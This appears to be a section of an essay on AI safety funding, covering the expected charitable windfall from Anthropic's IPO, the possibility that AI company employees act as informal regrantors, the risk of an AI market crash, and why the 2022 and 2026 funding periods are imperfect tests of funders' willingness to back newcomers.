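Much richer funders may soon join Coefficient Giving in backing AI safety. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which makes the co-founders' pledge to give away 80 percent of their shares worth $112 billion. The company also plans to put 5 percent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that valuation, into a public benefit fund. AI safety will have to compete for this money with causes such as global health and animal welfare. But even 1 percent of the co-founders' pledge would be about $1.1 billion, roughly what Coefficient Giving was on track to commit to AI safety in 2026.

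The money will take time to arrive, since many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects new AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that this projection assumes that OpenAI lists its shares as well.

New donors could help newcomers in a way that a larger Coefficient Giving can't, because they may know people no grantmaker has heard of. An engineer at an AI company, for example, may know that a former colleague is excellent even if she has published nothing. If 500 such employees each made one grant, they would act much like the Future Fund's regrantors, but with less supervision. If they gave their money to Coefficient Giving or Longview instead, the same few grantmakers would have to judge even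 more proposals.

The money could also disappear again. In October 2026 Austin Chen of Manifund wrote *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) for an AI safety strategy summit and collected comments from about five people. His first question is how likely the leading AI companies are to lose something like 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported that Claude had estimated the chance at 10 percent, and said their own guess would have been higher. Chen suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz also have much of their wealth invested in AI, so these older donors might have less to give just as the new ones ran out of money.

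If a crash came, AI safety could lose several of its largest sources of money at once, whereas in 2022 it lost one. A commenter replied to Chen that this might not matter much, because a crash would probably mean AI was advancing more slowly and the work was less urgent. But a founder who had just hired six people would still need money to pay them. The risk of a crash is also a reason for funders to give new organizations two or three years of funding in advance, while the money is available, since first-time founders have fewer contacts to turn to in an emergency.

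### Why neither period is a clean test

In 2022 only 15 percent of the Future Fund's money went to AI, and the fund lasted about nine months. It simultaneously changed how much money was available, how fast decisions were made and who made them. The most informative comparison is between the open call and regranting, but these also differed in several ways. Regrantors had months rather than the open call's three weeks, made smaller grants and could approach people who had never thought of applying.

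In 2026, funding increased while AI was changing quickly. In September the heads of four leading AI companies agreed that the field should slow down, and Astral Codex Ten wrote that there was a lot of interest in AI safety and that opportunities to get involved had "never been better". A scientist who founds an organization that autumn may be responding to the news rather than to Tailwind. Coefficient Giving was also hiring more grantmakers, approving grants faster and searching harder for founders, so no one could tell from an increase in new organizations alone which change had caused it.

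Neither period shows the effect of a large funder lowering only its demand for a track record while keeping its budget the same. Regranting came closest, but the regrantors chose people they already had some reason to trust. In 2026 Coefficient Giving clearly became willing to make larger and faster grants, but its standard for whom to fund may have changed very little. If Tailwind produces few new founders, its critics can say that it was still looking for the wrong people.

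A narrower test that doesn't depend on funders' standards will come in the spring of 2027, when many Anthropic employees will be able to sell most of their shares. Some could then pay for a pilot themselves. The money won't make them more capable, so if many leave to start safety organizations, pay and security had been holding back people who could already do the job. If hardly any leave, funders will have less reason to think that larger salaries and faster grants will persuade them to.
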